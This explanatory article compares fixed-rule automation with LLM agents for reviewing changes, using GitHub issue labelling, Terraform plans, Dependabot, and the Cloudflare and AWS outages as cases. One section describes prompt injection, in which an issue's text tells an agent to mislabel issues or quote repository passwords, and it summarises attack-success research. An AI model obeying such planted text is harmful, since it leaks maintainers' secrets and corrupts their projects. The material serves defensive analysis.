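# Reviewing automated changes: fixed scripts compared with AI agents that act on what they read

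## What it means to review an automated change

An automated change is an alteration to program code, cloud infrastructure or stored records that software makes without a person acting at each step. Much of this software is deterministic automation, which follows rules written in advance and gives the same result for the same input and starting state. Some of it now runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. The model picks the next action based on what it has just read. In either case, someone has to answer for the change. How the software's next action is determined largely affects whether that person can foresee the change, check it, trace it later or notice that it went wrong.

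### One job in two versions

Many software projects keep their files in a repository, a shared folder with a full history, on the hosting service GitHub. Users report a fault or request a feature by opening an "issue" there, a post with a title and a body. On a public project, even a stranger can open one. Maintainers attach labels such as "bug" or "question" so that the right colleague finds the issue. They can automate this with a workflow, a job that starts on an event such as a new issue, on a schedule, or when someone launches it by hand. *Workflows*, a page of GitHub's documentation, lists labelling new issues as an example. A file in the repository defines what the job does.

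Maintainers usually change such a file through a pull request, a proposed set of file changes that someone can inspect before merging it into the project. Colleagues read the differences line by line, automated tests run, and, according to GitHub's *About pull requests*, the pull request keeps a history of what changed and why. So a person can inspect the labelling job before it runs, but the labels it later attaches are not file changes. They don't go through a pull request, and by default they take effect at once.

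The simpler version of the job uses a list of keywords. *auto-labeler*, an add-on for GitHub, reads a short file that pairs each label with text patterns, and it adds the label when a pattern appears in the title or body. The pattern for "bug" matches the whole word "bug" or "bugs". A simplified rule might check only the title, try "bug", "question" and "enhancement" in that order, and stop at the first match. Anyone who had read the file could predict this rule's mistakes. It would label an issue titled "not a bug, just a question" as "bug", and it would give no label to one titled "app crashes on start".

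For the other version, GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) prints a complete labelling agent and calls the job the "hello world" of its kind. The settings at the top of the file start the agent when someone opens or reopens an issue, limit it to five minutes, and allow it to read issues, attach any of seven labels, and post comments. The instructions below them, a few sentences of ordinary English, are to list the open issues that have no label, analyse each one, add a fitting label, research the issue in the project's code, and write the author a comment that explains the label and suggests how to address the issue.

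An agent is a language model run in a loop that chooses each tool call based on its instructions and everything it has read so far. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines it more briefly as tools in a loop to achieve a goal, where the goal implies that the loop stops at some point. A tool call is one structured request to act, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. An ordinary program carries out each request, not the model. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The program sends the model its instructions and a list of tools, and the model returns the name of a tool with its arguments. The program then runs the operation, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. This repeats until the model returns something other than a tool request. In the labelling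 job, the first call might fetch the unlabelled issues, which adds their full text to the conversation. The second might search the code for a file that one of them mentions, the third might attach a label, and the fourth might post the comment.

### The two versions as functions

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, write a deterministic step as sₖ₊₁ = fₖ(sₖ, xₖ). The state after the step depends on the state before it and on the input, and the same pair always gives the same successor. The keyword rule always starts from an unlabelled issue, so the state drops out and a simpler expression remains:

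a = f(x)

Here x is the title, f is the rule file and a is the label. The agent needs a longer one. *ReAct* (2022), the paper whose loop many agents now follow, has the agent draw its action at step t from a policy π that takes in the whole context up to that point. With a separate symbol p for the maintainers' instructions, this gives:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | p, cₜ), where cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

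Each o is something the agent has read (an issue, a file, an error message) and each a is something it has done. A maintainer can read f in a minute, but nobody can read π that way because it is a trained model. Most of cₜ also does not exist yet when a colleague approves the workflow file. Under the keyword rule, the title of one issue does not affect the label of another. GitHub's agent, however, lists all the unlabelled issues in one run, so one stranger's text can still be in the context when the agent labels somebody else's issue.

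The rule has four possible outcomes: three labels and no label. (If it could attach several labels at once there would be 2³ = 8.) Now give an agent ten tools and a limit of eight calls. There are ten sequences of one call, a hundred of two, and so on, and with the empty run the total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁸ = 111,111,111

sequences of tool names. Arguments come on top of that. In a project with 50 open issues and seven permitted labels, the single tool that attaches a label already allows 350 different calls, and a tool that posts a comment accepts any text whatever.

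This figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because most of those sequences make no sense and a competent model will hardly ever produce them. Settings can also limit the agent's effects without limiting how it produces them. If seven labels are permitted, for example, an issue can gain only one of 2⁷ = 128 sets of labels. But the comment isn't restricted to a list of options, so nobody can check the agent by going through every case, as they can with the rule.

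### Text that the agent takes for an instruction

Strangers write part of cₜ, and they can write it to influence the agent. Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent will read so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Someone might open an issue that ends with a request to mark every open issue "good-first-issue", or to look for passwords in the repository and quote them in the comment. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) explains that this can work because the instructions, the issue and the results of earlier calls all go into one growing document, and the model produces whatever continues that document best. A note saying that the issue text is "for information only" is more text in the same document, and it may or may not work.

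The name "prompt injection" dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against the comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can mark the contents of the form field as data and the engine will never execute them. A language model has no such division; it only predicts the next piece of text. He therefore thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete cure, and he advises designers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges. The keyword rule has privileges too, but a hostile title can at most make it apply the wrong one of its three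 labels.

Planted text doesn't have to look like a command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) defines prompt injection as content that tries to influence a decision its source has no authority to settle. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent handling a refund to go by the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer's evidence falsely states, as a plain fact, that the authorised total is $1,074.99, and an agent that believes it pays out too much. In the labelling job, the equivalent would be an issue that says the maintainers have already classed it as a duplicate. This wider definition catches attacks that the narrower one misses, but people find it harder to apply. Two annotators who checked 111 draft cases agreed on the authority condition in 84.7% of them, compared with 92.8% and 98.2% for the other two conditions, even though each case was supposed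 to state the boundary in the user's request.

### Randomness and content-dependence

People often call agents unpredictable without saying whether they mean random or content-dependent. A system is random if the same input can lead to different actions, and content-dependent if what it reads during a run determines what it does next. Reviewers can test for randomness by repeating a run with nothing changed, and for content-dependence by changing only the input.

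*Building an internal agent*, a post about work at the company Imprint, describes an agent that read the last ten messages in a chat channel, looked up the pull request linked in each, and marked those that no longer needed attention as "merged". Sometimes it marked pull requests that nobody had merged, and colleagues then passed over work that still needed a review. A script with the same tools and permissions replaced the model, so the only change was in how the next call was chosen. The post doesn't say whether the model would have made the same mistake again on the same ten messages. If so, something in the messages misled it and repeating the run would not have helped; otherwise, comparing several runs might have caught the mistake.

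Either property can occur without the other. GitHub's tutorial *Adding labels to issues* suggests a job that puts the label "triage" on every new issue regardless of its content, and that job has neither property. A job that assigns each new issue to a maintainer chosen at random has only randomness.

| | The input makes no difference to the action | The input selects the action |
|---|---|---|
| **Same input, same action** | The label "triage" on every new issue | The keyword rule |
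| **Same input, possibly different action** | A maintainer drawn by lot for every new issue | The labelling agent |

Removing the randomness from an agent would not make it as easy to review as a script. The randomness comes mainly from sampling: the model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software around it draws one. At a setting called temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable piece, which in theory removes the randomness, though Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that hosted models still vary a little. If this variation were removed too, the agent's function would become aₜ = g(p, cₜ), with no probability in it, but cₜ would still contain every issue the agent had read. In the table, the agent would move up one cell but stay in the right-hand column.

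Zhang and colleagues ran all their experiments at temperature 0. They built 90 cases in three settings, one of them an open-source repository where the agent is a maintainer's bot and outside contributors are the attackers. Each case specifies one harmful outcome in advance, such as the inflated refund, and scorers look for it in the agent's actions or output. They ran each of five models 1,433 times with planted text and no defence, and the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time. Random variation remaining in the hosted models can hardly explain these successes, because chance would seldom produce the exact sum the attacker had named. None of the five models was among the strongest available by the time the paper appeared, so the rate may not carry over to newer ones, but the point about temperature does not depend on the rate.

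The keyword rule and a temperature-0 agent now share a cell, although only the agent is hard to review. In *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026) distinguish between outside text that selects among branches fixed before the run and outside text that introduces unplanned operations. A title can only select one of the keyword rule's branches, while an issue can lead the agent to perform any operation its tools allow, planned or not. A script can use a language model and still have fixed branches. If it has the model choose one of three labels and discards any other answer, it again has four possible outcomes, although a hostile issue can still cause the wrong one.

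Some jobs do need the open-ended kind. Chow and colleagues give the example of a request to find the boss's email and do whatever it says. Such jobs may be less common than the popularity of agents suggests. Chow and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the tasks in WebArena, a test set for agents that operate websites. It found that no task required the agent to take its operations from what it read, provided that the sites offered a complete set of trusted commands, which real websites seldom do.

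### Predicting, reviewing, reconstructing, noticing

Predicting a change means saying before a run what the software can do, or what it will do on a given input. GitHub's *Under the hood* says automation must be predictable to have lasting value. A maintainer can predict what the keyword rule will do by reading f and applying it to a title. For the agent, a maintainer can predict limits. For example, the settings rule out the label "security" because it is not among the seven allowed labels, but which of the seven an issue will get depends on text that nobody has written yet.

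Reviewing a change means inspecting it before it takes effect, with the power to stop it. A reviewer can review the program once or review each action it proposes. For a deterministic script, a single review provides considerable assurance, because the approved file determines what happens on every later input, including inputs the reviewer didn't think of. An agent's file determines much less of what the agent will do, so a reviewer who wants the same assurance has to check the individual labels and comments, which removes much of the reason for automating the job.

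Reconstruction happens after the change, when someone establishes what the system did, on what input and with whose authority. If the project has kept the issue title and the version of the rule file, rerunning the rule shows what happened. Rerunning the agent may give a different result. Mandl and colleagues argue that an exact repeat is unnecessary if the organisation keeps the starting state, the path the run took, the verdict of the check that approved the result, and the state that followed. Another of GitHub's labelling agents keeps a less complete record. According to GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026), it posts a table after each run with the issue number, the labels, a confidence level and a reason. The table helps colleagues correct labels, but the model writes the reasons itself, and the table doesn't include the issue's text at the time of the run, which the issue's author may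 have edited since.

The remaining task is to notice when a run departs from what the system normally does, preferably while there is still time to act. David C advises organisations to know what normal operation looks like and to log enough to detect departures from it, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. Normal operation is easy to define for the keyword rule, but harder for the agent that posts the table. On 29 May 2026 the agent took 7 turns of its loop in the morning and 28 at midday, with the same workflow and model, and both runs succeeded. GitHub attributed the difference to the number and complexity of the issues waiting in the queue. An alarm set at three times the morning's number of turns would have gone off during the midday run, which ended by labelling two issues.

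## Terraform plans and dependency bots: changes that can be read before they are applied

The keyword rule is only a few lines long, so a maintainer can predict what it will do by reading it. Most software that changes infrastructure or code is far too long for that, so some of it shows people the proposed change instead. Terraform, a HashiCorp program, lists the changes it intends to make to cloud infrastructure before making them. Dependency bots, which keep a project's third-party code up to date, put each update into a pull request. In both cases a person can read the change before it is applied, but still has to take part of it on trust.

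### How Terraform computes a plan

Engineers who use Terraform describe the infrastructure they want in text files, which together form the configuration. Each virtual machine, database or network in it is called a resource. Terraform keeps a state file, a record of the resources it manages and the values they had after its last run. As HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure* explains, this record lets Terraform match each resource in the configuration to a real object in the cloud. Terraform reads and changes these objects through plug-ins called providers, typically one for each cloud company.

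HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes three steps. Terraform reads the live resources to bring its record up to date, compares the configuration with the updated record, and proposes actions that should make the live resources match the configuration. In symbols:

P = read(S, L)

D = plan(C, P)

Terraform updates its recorded state to match the live resources, then compares the updated record with the configuration to produce a list of proposed actions. Reviewers won't read all the code that produces this list, including the provider's code. They don't need to, because Terraform computes the list for the current inputs and prints it.

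The worked example in HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* asks for a virtual machine on Amazon's cloud with the most recent image of the Ubuntu operating system. Terraform looks up the image while planning and writes its identifier into the plan, so the same files could produce a different plan next month. Terraform therefore belongs in the same cell as the keyword rule in the table of randomness and content-dependence. The plan ends with a count, in this case four resources to add, none to change and none to destroy.

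The tutorial then changes a secret key that the configuration passes to one of these resources, a generated name. The edit is small, but the plan lists one resource to destroy and one to add, because the provider can't change that value on an existing resource and has to replace the resource. Replacing a generated name does no harm. But if the resource were a database, an equally small edit could delete its data, and a colleague who read only the changed lines might not realise this.

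### From saved plan to applied change

An engineer can save a Terraform plan to a file and print it for colleagues. Terraform can also output the plan in a machine-readable format that lists the action planned for each resource, the resource's values before and after the change, and the values that Terraform doesn't know yet. A script can therefore do part of the review, for example by rejecting any plan that deletes a database.

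The command "terraform apply" carries out the plan. If it is run without a saved plan, it computes a new one and prompts for approval. When given a saved plan, Terraform performs only the changes listed in the file, but it starts without prompting, so whoever sets up the process has to make sure that someone approves the plan beforehand.

The plan that people review can differ from the one that runs. Terraform calls a plan "speculative" if it is not saved, because it describes the effect of a change without any intent to apply it. Teams use speculative plans to check a change before sending it for code review. HashiCorp warns that other changes to the same infrastructure in the meantime can alter the effect, and tells engineers to check the final plan before applying it. A colleague who reads a speculative plan and approves the pull request on Monday may not have seen everything in the plan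 that Terraform computes on Wednesday.

Terraform has a partial safeguard for saved plans. According to a reply in the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, every saved version of the state has a "lineage", which stays the same through a series of versions, and a "serial", a number that rises with each new one. The plan file contains both, and Terraform applies the plan only if both exactly match the latest state. If a colleague's run has updated the state since the review, someone has to make a new plan.

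Further checks take place during the run. According to HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle*, a design document for people who write providers, the provider plans each resource twice, once before the approval and again during the apply step, when Terraform has the results of the resources it depends on. For each value i of a resource, with pᵢ in the approved plan and rᵢ in the result, the rule is:

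- if pᵢ was known, rᵢ = pᵢ;
- if pᵢ was unknown, rᵢ may be any value of the declared type.

The machine in the tutorial must therefore have the size and image that the plan shows, but the cloud service can assign it any network address.

The plan file also helps to reconstruct a run afterwards. It holds the configuration, the state before the run, the provider versions and the input variables, which together cover the starting point and the approved action. It leaves out the values of environment variables, which engineers can use to pass settings to Terraform from outside the files. It also stores secrets in readable form, even those the configuration marks as sensitive, so an organisation that keeps plan files as evidence has to protect them as it would passwords.

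### What a plan cannot show

According to the design document, planning is meant only to predict the "approximate effect" of a later apply. The most visible gaps in a plan are the values that Terraform prints as "known after apply". Some of them come from the cloud service, and others depend on resources that don't exist yet. In the tutorial, the machine takes its name from a generated name, so neither is known until the run, which produces "apt-zebra". An unknown name does no harm, but an unknown address in a firewall rule is more serious because it may be exactly what the reviewer needed to check.

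A plan can also be wrong about the current state of live resources. The staleness check won't catch a manual change made after planning, because the serial number changes when Terraform writes a new state, but not when someone alters a live resource on the cloud company's website. Changes made before planning usually do show up. According to IBM's *New Feature*, Terraform 0.15.4 and later versions report the changes they find, whereas earlier versions silently updated the state file. But the design document calls this detection a "best effort". Some values can be written but not read back, and a provider may be unable to query a cloud service's newer features. Engineers can also turn off the reading step to save time, but Terraform then ignores outside changes and the plan may be incomplete or incorrect.

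A result that disagrees with the plan always points to a bug in the provider, according to a reply to smartaquarius10's question *Root resource was present, but now absent in terraform?* on HashiCorp's forum. Terraform then stops, because later resources would otherwise receive different inputs from those in the plan. The provider has already acted by then, so stopping limits the damage but doesn't undo it. HashiCorp's *Provider produced inconsistent result after apply* describes a common cause. A cloud service reports that it has created a resource a moment before the resource can be read, so Terraform finds nothing and stops. The resource may well exist but be missing from the state file, and someone has to add it there or delete it and start again. Terraform doesn't raise some of these errors for providers built with its original development kit, so their mismatches can go unreported.

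Terraform itself can fail. IBM's *v1.1.0/v1.1.1 Bug* describes two old versions in which some runs made none of the planned changes, reported success and saved an empty state file. Reading the plan carefully would not have revealed the failure.

These gaps are narrower than those an agent leaves. After approval, a value that Terraform learns during the run can fill a blank in the list of actions people have already seen, but it cannot add an action, as text that an agent reads can. This is true even if an agent wrote the configuration, because Terraform computes the plan the same way, and a reviewer can read that plan without knowing what the agent had read.

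### How a dependency bot turns a release into a pull request

Most software relies on packages, pieces of code that other people publish and maintain. A project lists the packages it needs, with their versions, in a file called a manifest. Bots such as Renovate and GitHub's Dependabot automate the work of updating the manifest when new versions appear.

GitHub's *Dependabot version updates* explains that maintainers turn the bot on by adding a settings file that gives the location of the manifests. Dependabot checks for outdated packages, compares version numbers to decide whether to update, and opens a pull request that puts the new version in the manifest. By default it waits until a version is three days old, to give new releases time to stabilise, but it skips the wait for security updates, which replace versions with known weaknesses. It can also update the ready-made components that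 a workflow uses, which would include any that the labelling job relies on.

The bot follows a deterministic rule, and its pull request is usually short. GitHub advises the maintainer to check that the tests pass, read the changelog and release notes in the pull request's summary, and merge. For example, the Terraform tutorial fixes Amazon's provider at version 6.2.0. A pull request for the next version would change that number and the matching entry in a lock file, which records the exact versions in use. It would not contain the new provider's code. A pull request includes the new code only if the project keeps copies of its packages in its own repository, which is called vendoring.

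The reviewer can therefore confirm which version the project will use, but not what that version does. The package's publisher usually writes the release notes too, so the notes offer little protection if someone has taken over the publisher's account. Tests show whether the functions the project uses still work, but a package that copies passwords can pass them all. The three-day wait helps only if somebody else notices the problem in that time.

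Provider updates are a more complicated case, because the provider computes part of every Terraform plan. A maintainer who tests the update by running a plan is therefore relying partly on the new provider's own output. The plan may still reveal an ordinary bug, but a malicious provider could produce a correct plan and cause harm later.

### What people, bots and agents propose

In *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (October 2026), Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe compared the infrastructure changes that people, bots and agents propose. They collected GitHub pull requests opened between January 2025 and May 2026 that mention Terraform or one of four similar tools and change at least one of its files. They could classify 349,156 of these, from 49,241 repositories.

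They counted a pull request as the work of a disclosed agent if an agent's account had opened it or its description carried an agent's signature. In the rest, they searched every commit for traces such as an agent's email address or a line naming an agent as co-author. If they found one, they counted the request as the work of a "silent" agent, meaning one not disclosed in the pull request itself. They attributed requests without a trace to an automation bot if GitHub listed the account as a bot, and to a human otherwise. Agents that left no trace were therefore counted as human, so the number of undisclosed agents is a minimum.

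| Author | Pull requests | Median lines changed | Median files changed | Merged | Difference from humans in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 199,343 | 71 | 4 | 78.9% | – |
| Automation bot | 111,192 | 26 | 1 | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Undisclosed agent | 27,842 | 302 | 8 | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agent | 10,779 | 247 | 7 | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

A typical bot request gives a reviewer 26 lines in one file to read, while a typical request from an undisclosed agent has more than eleven times as many lines, spread over eight files. Before May 2025, agents opened fewer than 100 of these requests a month, but in May 2026 they opened 8,057.

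The bots' requests are also much more alike. Two language models sorted the changes by type, and the researchers corrected the shares using a sample checked by hand. By this estimate, 88.2% of bot requests are upgrades to a new version. The most common type for undisclosed agents is creating new infrastructure, which makes up 19.9% of their requests, compared with 21.4% for humans. Undisclosed agents' work is spread across creating, extending, modifying and fixing much as people's is, and Barrak and colleagues could not establish a difference from humans for any type of change. Disclosed agents create new infrastructure more often, in 34.0% of their requests.

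Some of these types need closer reading than others. When agents of either kind extended existing infrastructure, 24.1% of their requests broadened permissions. About a quarter of their migrations and removals might destroy a resource that holds data, although the researchers call that figure tentative. A plan would often show such a deletion, but the reviewer would have to know to look for it, and an agent's name on the request is less of a clue than a bot's.

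### What the merge rates measure

Undisclosed agents have the highest merge rate overall, 8.5 points above humans, because people use them in repositories that accept more requests. Repositories with requests from these agents merge 86.2% of human requests, compared with 75.6% in other repositories. Within the same repository, after adjusting for size, tool and month, the agents' merge rate is 4.0 points below that of humans.

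Disclosed agents have a larger deficit, which differences in the type of change don't explain. Reviewers may look harder at work that openly comes from an agent, or the developers behind these requests may have supervised it less. Results for GitHub's agent Copilot fit either explanation. Projects merged 86.6% of its requests when a developer submitted the agent's commits, and 70.3% when the agent opened the request itself. This gap may also arise because developers submit only the work they already like.

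The bots' merge rate of 51.8% is low mostly because they open a request for each new version of a package and close the older requests when a newer one replaces them. If versions 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 come out before a maintainer responds, the bot opens three requests and the maintainer merges only the last. The project has accepted the update, but the bot's merge rate is one in three. In a smaller set of requests that Barrak and colleagues examined for the reasons they closed, newer versions had superseded 69.6% of the bot requests that closed without merging, and maintainers had explicitly rejected an estimated 1.4%.

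Explicit rejection was rare for every group, and nobody had left a reason on 75.4% of the disclosed agents' unmerged requests. We can therefore infer little about the quality of a change from whether it was merged. The researchers acknowledge that merging measures acceptance, not quality. They did not observe whether the changes had faults or whether reviewers found them, which would take experiments in which someone knows the faults in advance.

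The researchers did examine the content of some Terraform changes, using a program that detects six kinds of potentially wasteful settings. They paired each agent pull request with a human one from the same repository and period, which gave 2,645 pairs for Amazon's cloud. Agents introduced at least one such setting in 10.4% of cases and humans in 10.3%. In pairs where both pull requests were merged, the figures were 8.9% and 8.8%, so maintainers had let these settings through at nearly the same rate whoever wrote them. A quarter of the confirmed cases came with a stated reason, so not all of them were mistakes. The most common by far was a state file with no shared remote storage, which an automated check could catch whether an agent or a human wrote the change.

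### Merging without review

A pull request lets people review a change before it is merged, but they don't always do so. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, July 2026) reports figures for 2,860 public repositories that had received both agent and human pull requests. The figures cover all kinds of code, not only infrastructure. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent requests had received no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, slightly below the share for human requests, which had stayed at about 14%. The share of repositories that merged all their agent requests without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026.

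People seem less eager to merge agents' work unread than they were at first, at least in these projects. Requests also took longer to merge. The median wait for agent requests rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two to three hours by early 2026, while the median for human requests rose from about five hours to about eight. But Agarwal and colleagues cite another study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both trends could be true if more requests were reviewed but each review was lighter.

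It also matters who does the reviewing. Averaged over projects and the whole period, the merged requests divide as follows.

| People in the review | Agent requests | Human requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the request's author | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The first row is well above 12% because it includes the early months and gives a small project the same weight as a large one. For agent requests, "author" here means the developer who started the agent, which treats the agent as that developer's tool. Under this definition, someone other than the author looked at 25.4% of agent requests and 48.0% of human ones. If the agent counts as the author instead, the developer becomes an independent reader, and the share for agents rises to 65.5%. The researchers regard both definitions as defensible. The stricter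 one seems safer for reviewers, because a developer who wrote the instructions may share the misunderstanding that caused the agent's mistake.

*Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in data up to November 2025. The account that submitted a pull request also merged it in 77.51% of merged agent requests and 57.63% of merged human ones. Someone else may have commented before the merge, so a request merged this way was not necessarily unreviewed. GitHub records who took part but not how closely they read the changes, so neither study measures how careful the reviews were.

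### An imitation of Dependabot

People who receive hundreds of nearly identical bot requests can stop checking them carefully. *Surprise*, by Checkmarx, the security company that discovered the campaign, describes how attackers in July 2023 added malicious commits to hundreds of public and private repositories and made them look like Dependabot's in the project history. Some commits added a workflow that sent the project's stored secrets to the attackers. Others altered website code to capture passwords that visitors typed in. Checkmarx thought the attackers chose the disguise because many developers don't check what Dependabot has changed.

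That is the company's interpretation of the attackers' motive, not a measurement of how people behave. The disguise also didn't get the attackers in. According to Checkmarx, which spoke to some of the victims, they put the code into the repositories themselves using stolen access tokens, which work like passwords but need no second proof of identity. CNCF's *Fake Dependabot commits*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on software projects, says instead that maintainers merged the commits. In Checkmarx's account, there was no pull request to review, and the bot's name could only help the attackers afterwards, if someone looking through the history skipped a commit because it seemed routine.

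A bot's changes are regular, which makes them easy to ignore but also makes an impostor's commits easy to spot when someone compares them with the bot's normal work. Dependabot updates version numbers and, in some projects, copies of packages. Neither task requires creating a new workflow or adding the same line to every script on a website. A simple rule about which files the bot may change could have flagged these commits as they arrived, from 8 July onwards. Checkmarx first noticed them on 24 July.

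## The Cloudflare outage of November 2025: a deterministic program that read a bad file

People can read a Terraform plan or a bot's pull request before the change takes effect. A lot of automation has no such review stage, and one program generates a data file that others load within seconds, many times a day. On 18 November 2025, such a file caused about three hours of errors on websites around the world, although every program involved followed fixed rules.

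The websites used Cloudflare, a company whose network passes visitors' requests to sites and filters out attacks. Tech Times' *Cloudflare Outage* (2026) says Cloudflare handles roughly 20% of global web traffic. Cloudflare's chief executive explained the failure the same day in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025), which includes the database query and the error message.

### From a permission to a crash

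Every request to a Cloudflare customer's site goes through a program called the core proxy. One of its modules, Bot Management, uses a machine-learning model to score how likely a request is to come from an automated visitor. Customers can block visitors based on this score. The module reads a file that lists the model's "features", the traits of a request that count towards the score. Cloudflare generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine on its network, because attackers change their methods quickly.

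The failure had five steps.

1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database cluster. Its tables are stored in a database called "r0", and users normally query them through another, called "default". Users already had implicit access to r0. The change made this access explicit, so that limits could apply to each user separately, and it also let users see descriptions of the r0 tables.
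2. The program that builds the feature file asks the cluster for the columns of a particular table. Its query gives the table's name but not the database's, so it now returned the columns from r0 as well, as duplicates.
3. The program wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features.
4. The Bot Management module sets aside memory for at most 200 features. It normally uses about 60, but the new file had more than 200.
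5. The check on the limit returned an error, and the code that received it had no way of handling one. It used "unwrap", a function in the programming language Rust that stops the program if it receives an error instead of a result. Visitors got an error page.

Some of the published figures don't agree. Prince writes that the file doubled in size, but doubling its usual 60 features would give only 120, and the number would have to more than triple to pass 200. He also writes that the query's output "more than" doubled, which allows for a larger increase but doesn't explain it. He gives the start of the failures as 11:20 in his text and 11:28 in his timeline. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan published a month later, gives the length of the outage as about two hours and ten minutes, but the timeline shows three hours between the first errors and the main recovery at 14:30. These differences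 don't affect the order of the steps. The times below come from the timeline.

Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of the proxy at the time, and only the new version returned errors. The old version kept serving pages but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked real visitors.

In both versions of the proxy, the bad file could only trigger an outcome that the code already allowed. It couldn't give the proxy a new task, whereas text in an issue title can do that to an AI agent like the one in the Cline incident of February 2026.

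### What people could have foreseen

To predict the outage, someone had to connect three facts and also know that the query produced the module's feature file. A reviewer could have learned from the module's code that a file with 201 features would stop it, and from the query that it named no database. The engineers who changed the permissions intended users to see more table descriptions.

With q for the query and n for the number of features in the file, the system was:

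file = q(tables, permissions)

proxy = runs if n(file) ≤ 200, stops if n(file) > 200

The people who wrote the query assumed that its results would only ever include the "default" database. As long as that was true, its output seemed to depend only on the tables. But to predict the output, people had to know the full starting state, including a permission setting in another system.

Prince doesn't describe how colleagues reviewed the permission change. They would have seen a sensible security improvement that made existing access explicit. Even a preview like a Terraform plan would have listed only the new permissions, not their effect on a query elsewhere.

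Cloudflare generated a new feature file every five minutes, or 288 a day, which was too many for anyone to review, and nobody did. Software releases went through more checks. According to *Code Orange*, a new version of a program first handles employees' traffic and then a growing percentage of customers', starting with those on free plans, and the system reverses the release automatically if it detects a problem. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds, although a bad feature file could stop the proxy just as a bad code change could. The file may have skipped the stages because it came from Cloudflare's own database and people trusted it.

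An automated test detected the errors at 11:31, three minutes after they began. Checking the file before distribution would have been more useful. The file had always had a fixed size, with about 60 features, so a program that compared each new file with the previous one could have held back the bad one, probably with a very low false positive rate. The only check in Prince's account is the proxy's own limit, which applied after distribution and stopped the proxy instead of rejecting the file.

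### Why it looked like an attack

Engineers began investigating at 11:32 and first saw trouble in Workers KV, a storage service that other Cloudflare products depend on. It was responding poorly and its traffic was high, so they tried limiting traffic and accounts. They suspected a distributed denial-of-service attack, in which many machines flood a service with requests. Cloudflare had recently faced a series of very large attacks of this kind.

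The errors also came and went, which Prince calls very unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare was rolling out the permission change gradually across the database cluster. Every five minutes the query ran on some part of the cluster, and it produced a bad file only if that part already had the new permissions. Each good file restored the network until the next bad one took it down again. The query was deterministic, but the engineers couldn't see which part of the cluster it had run on, so the failures looked irregular to them. The errors became constant once the whole cluster had the new permissions.

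Then, by coincidence, Cloudflare's public status page also went down. The page runs on other companies' infrastructure and doesn't depend on Cloudflare, so some of the team thought an attacker was targeting both it and Cloudflare's own systems.

By 13:37, two hours into the investigation, the engineers were confident that the feature file was the trigger, although Prince doesn't say why. At 14:24 they stopped generating and distributing new files and tested an older one. The service recovered, and at 14:30 they sent the older file to the whole network. This was close to a controlled experiment, because they changed only the program's input.

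From there they could work backwards from the error message to the failed call, the limit it had hit, the extra features that exceeded the limit, and the query and permissions that produced them. An engineer can check the last link by running the same query with the old and new permissions and comparing the row counts. Engineers can find the cause this way without relying on an explanation from the program itself.

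### The AWS outage: correct steps in a bad order

A month earlier, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, also had an outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the relative timing of several copies of one program; no program received a malformed file.

DynamoDB is a database service that many companies, and much of AWS itself, rely on. Customers' software finds it through DNS, which turns a name into a numeric address. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a plan that lists the machines that DynamoDB's names should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply the plans from separate locations, so that the work continues if one fails. Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. Afterward, it deletes plans that are much older.

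On the night of 19 October 2025, in AWS's region in Northern Virginia, the steps fell in this order:

1. One Enactor checked its plan, found it new enough and began to apply it, but ran into long delays.
2. The Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, wrote its old plan over the newer one for the region's main address.
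4. The second Enactor ran its clean-up and deleted the old plan, which was now the active one. DNS had no addresses left for DynamoDB in the region.

Programmers call this a race condition, which means the result depends on which of several simultaneous processes gets to a step first. Customers couldn't connect to DynamoDB from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time until sometime between 2:25 and 2:40 a.m., and the resulting failures in other AWS services lasted until the afternoon.

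Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a machine transcript of a talk by Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gives more detail. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and it is normal for each to wait sometimes. That night one Enactor failed to get the lock several times in a row and fell far behind. The next update should have repaired the damage, but every update also saves a pointer to the current plan so that operators can go back to it. There was no current plan to point to, and the code couldn't handle that, so the Enactors could make no further changes. Engineers had to restore the records by hand.

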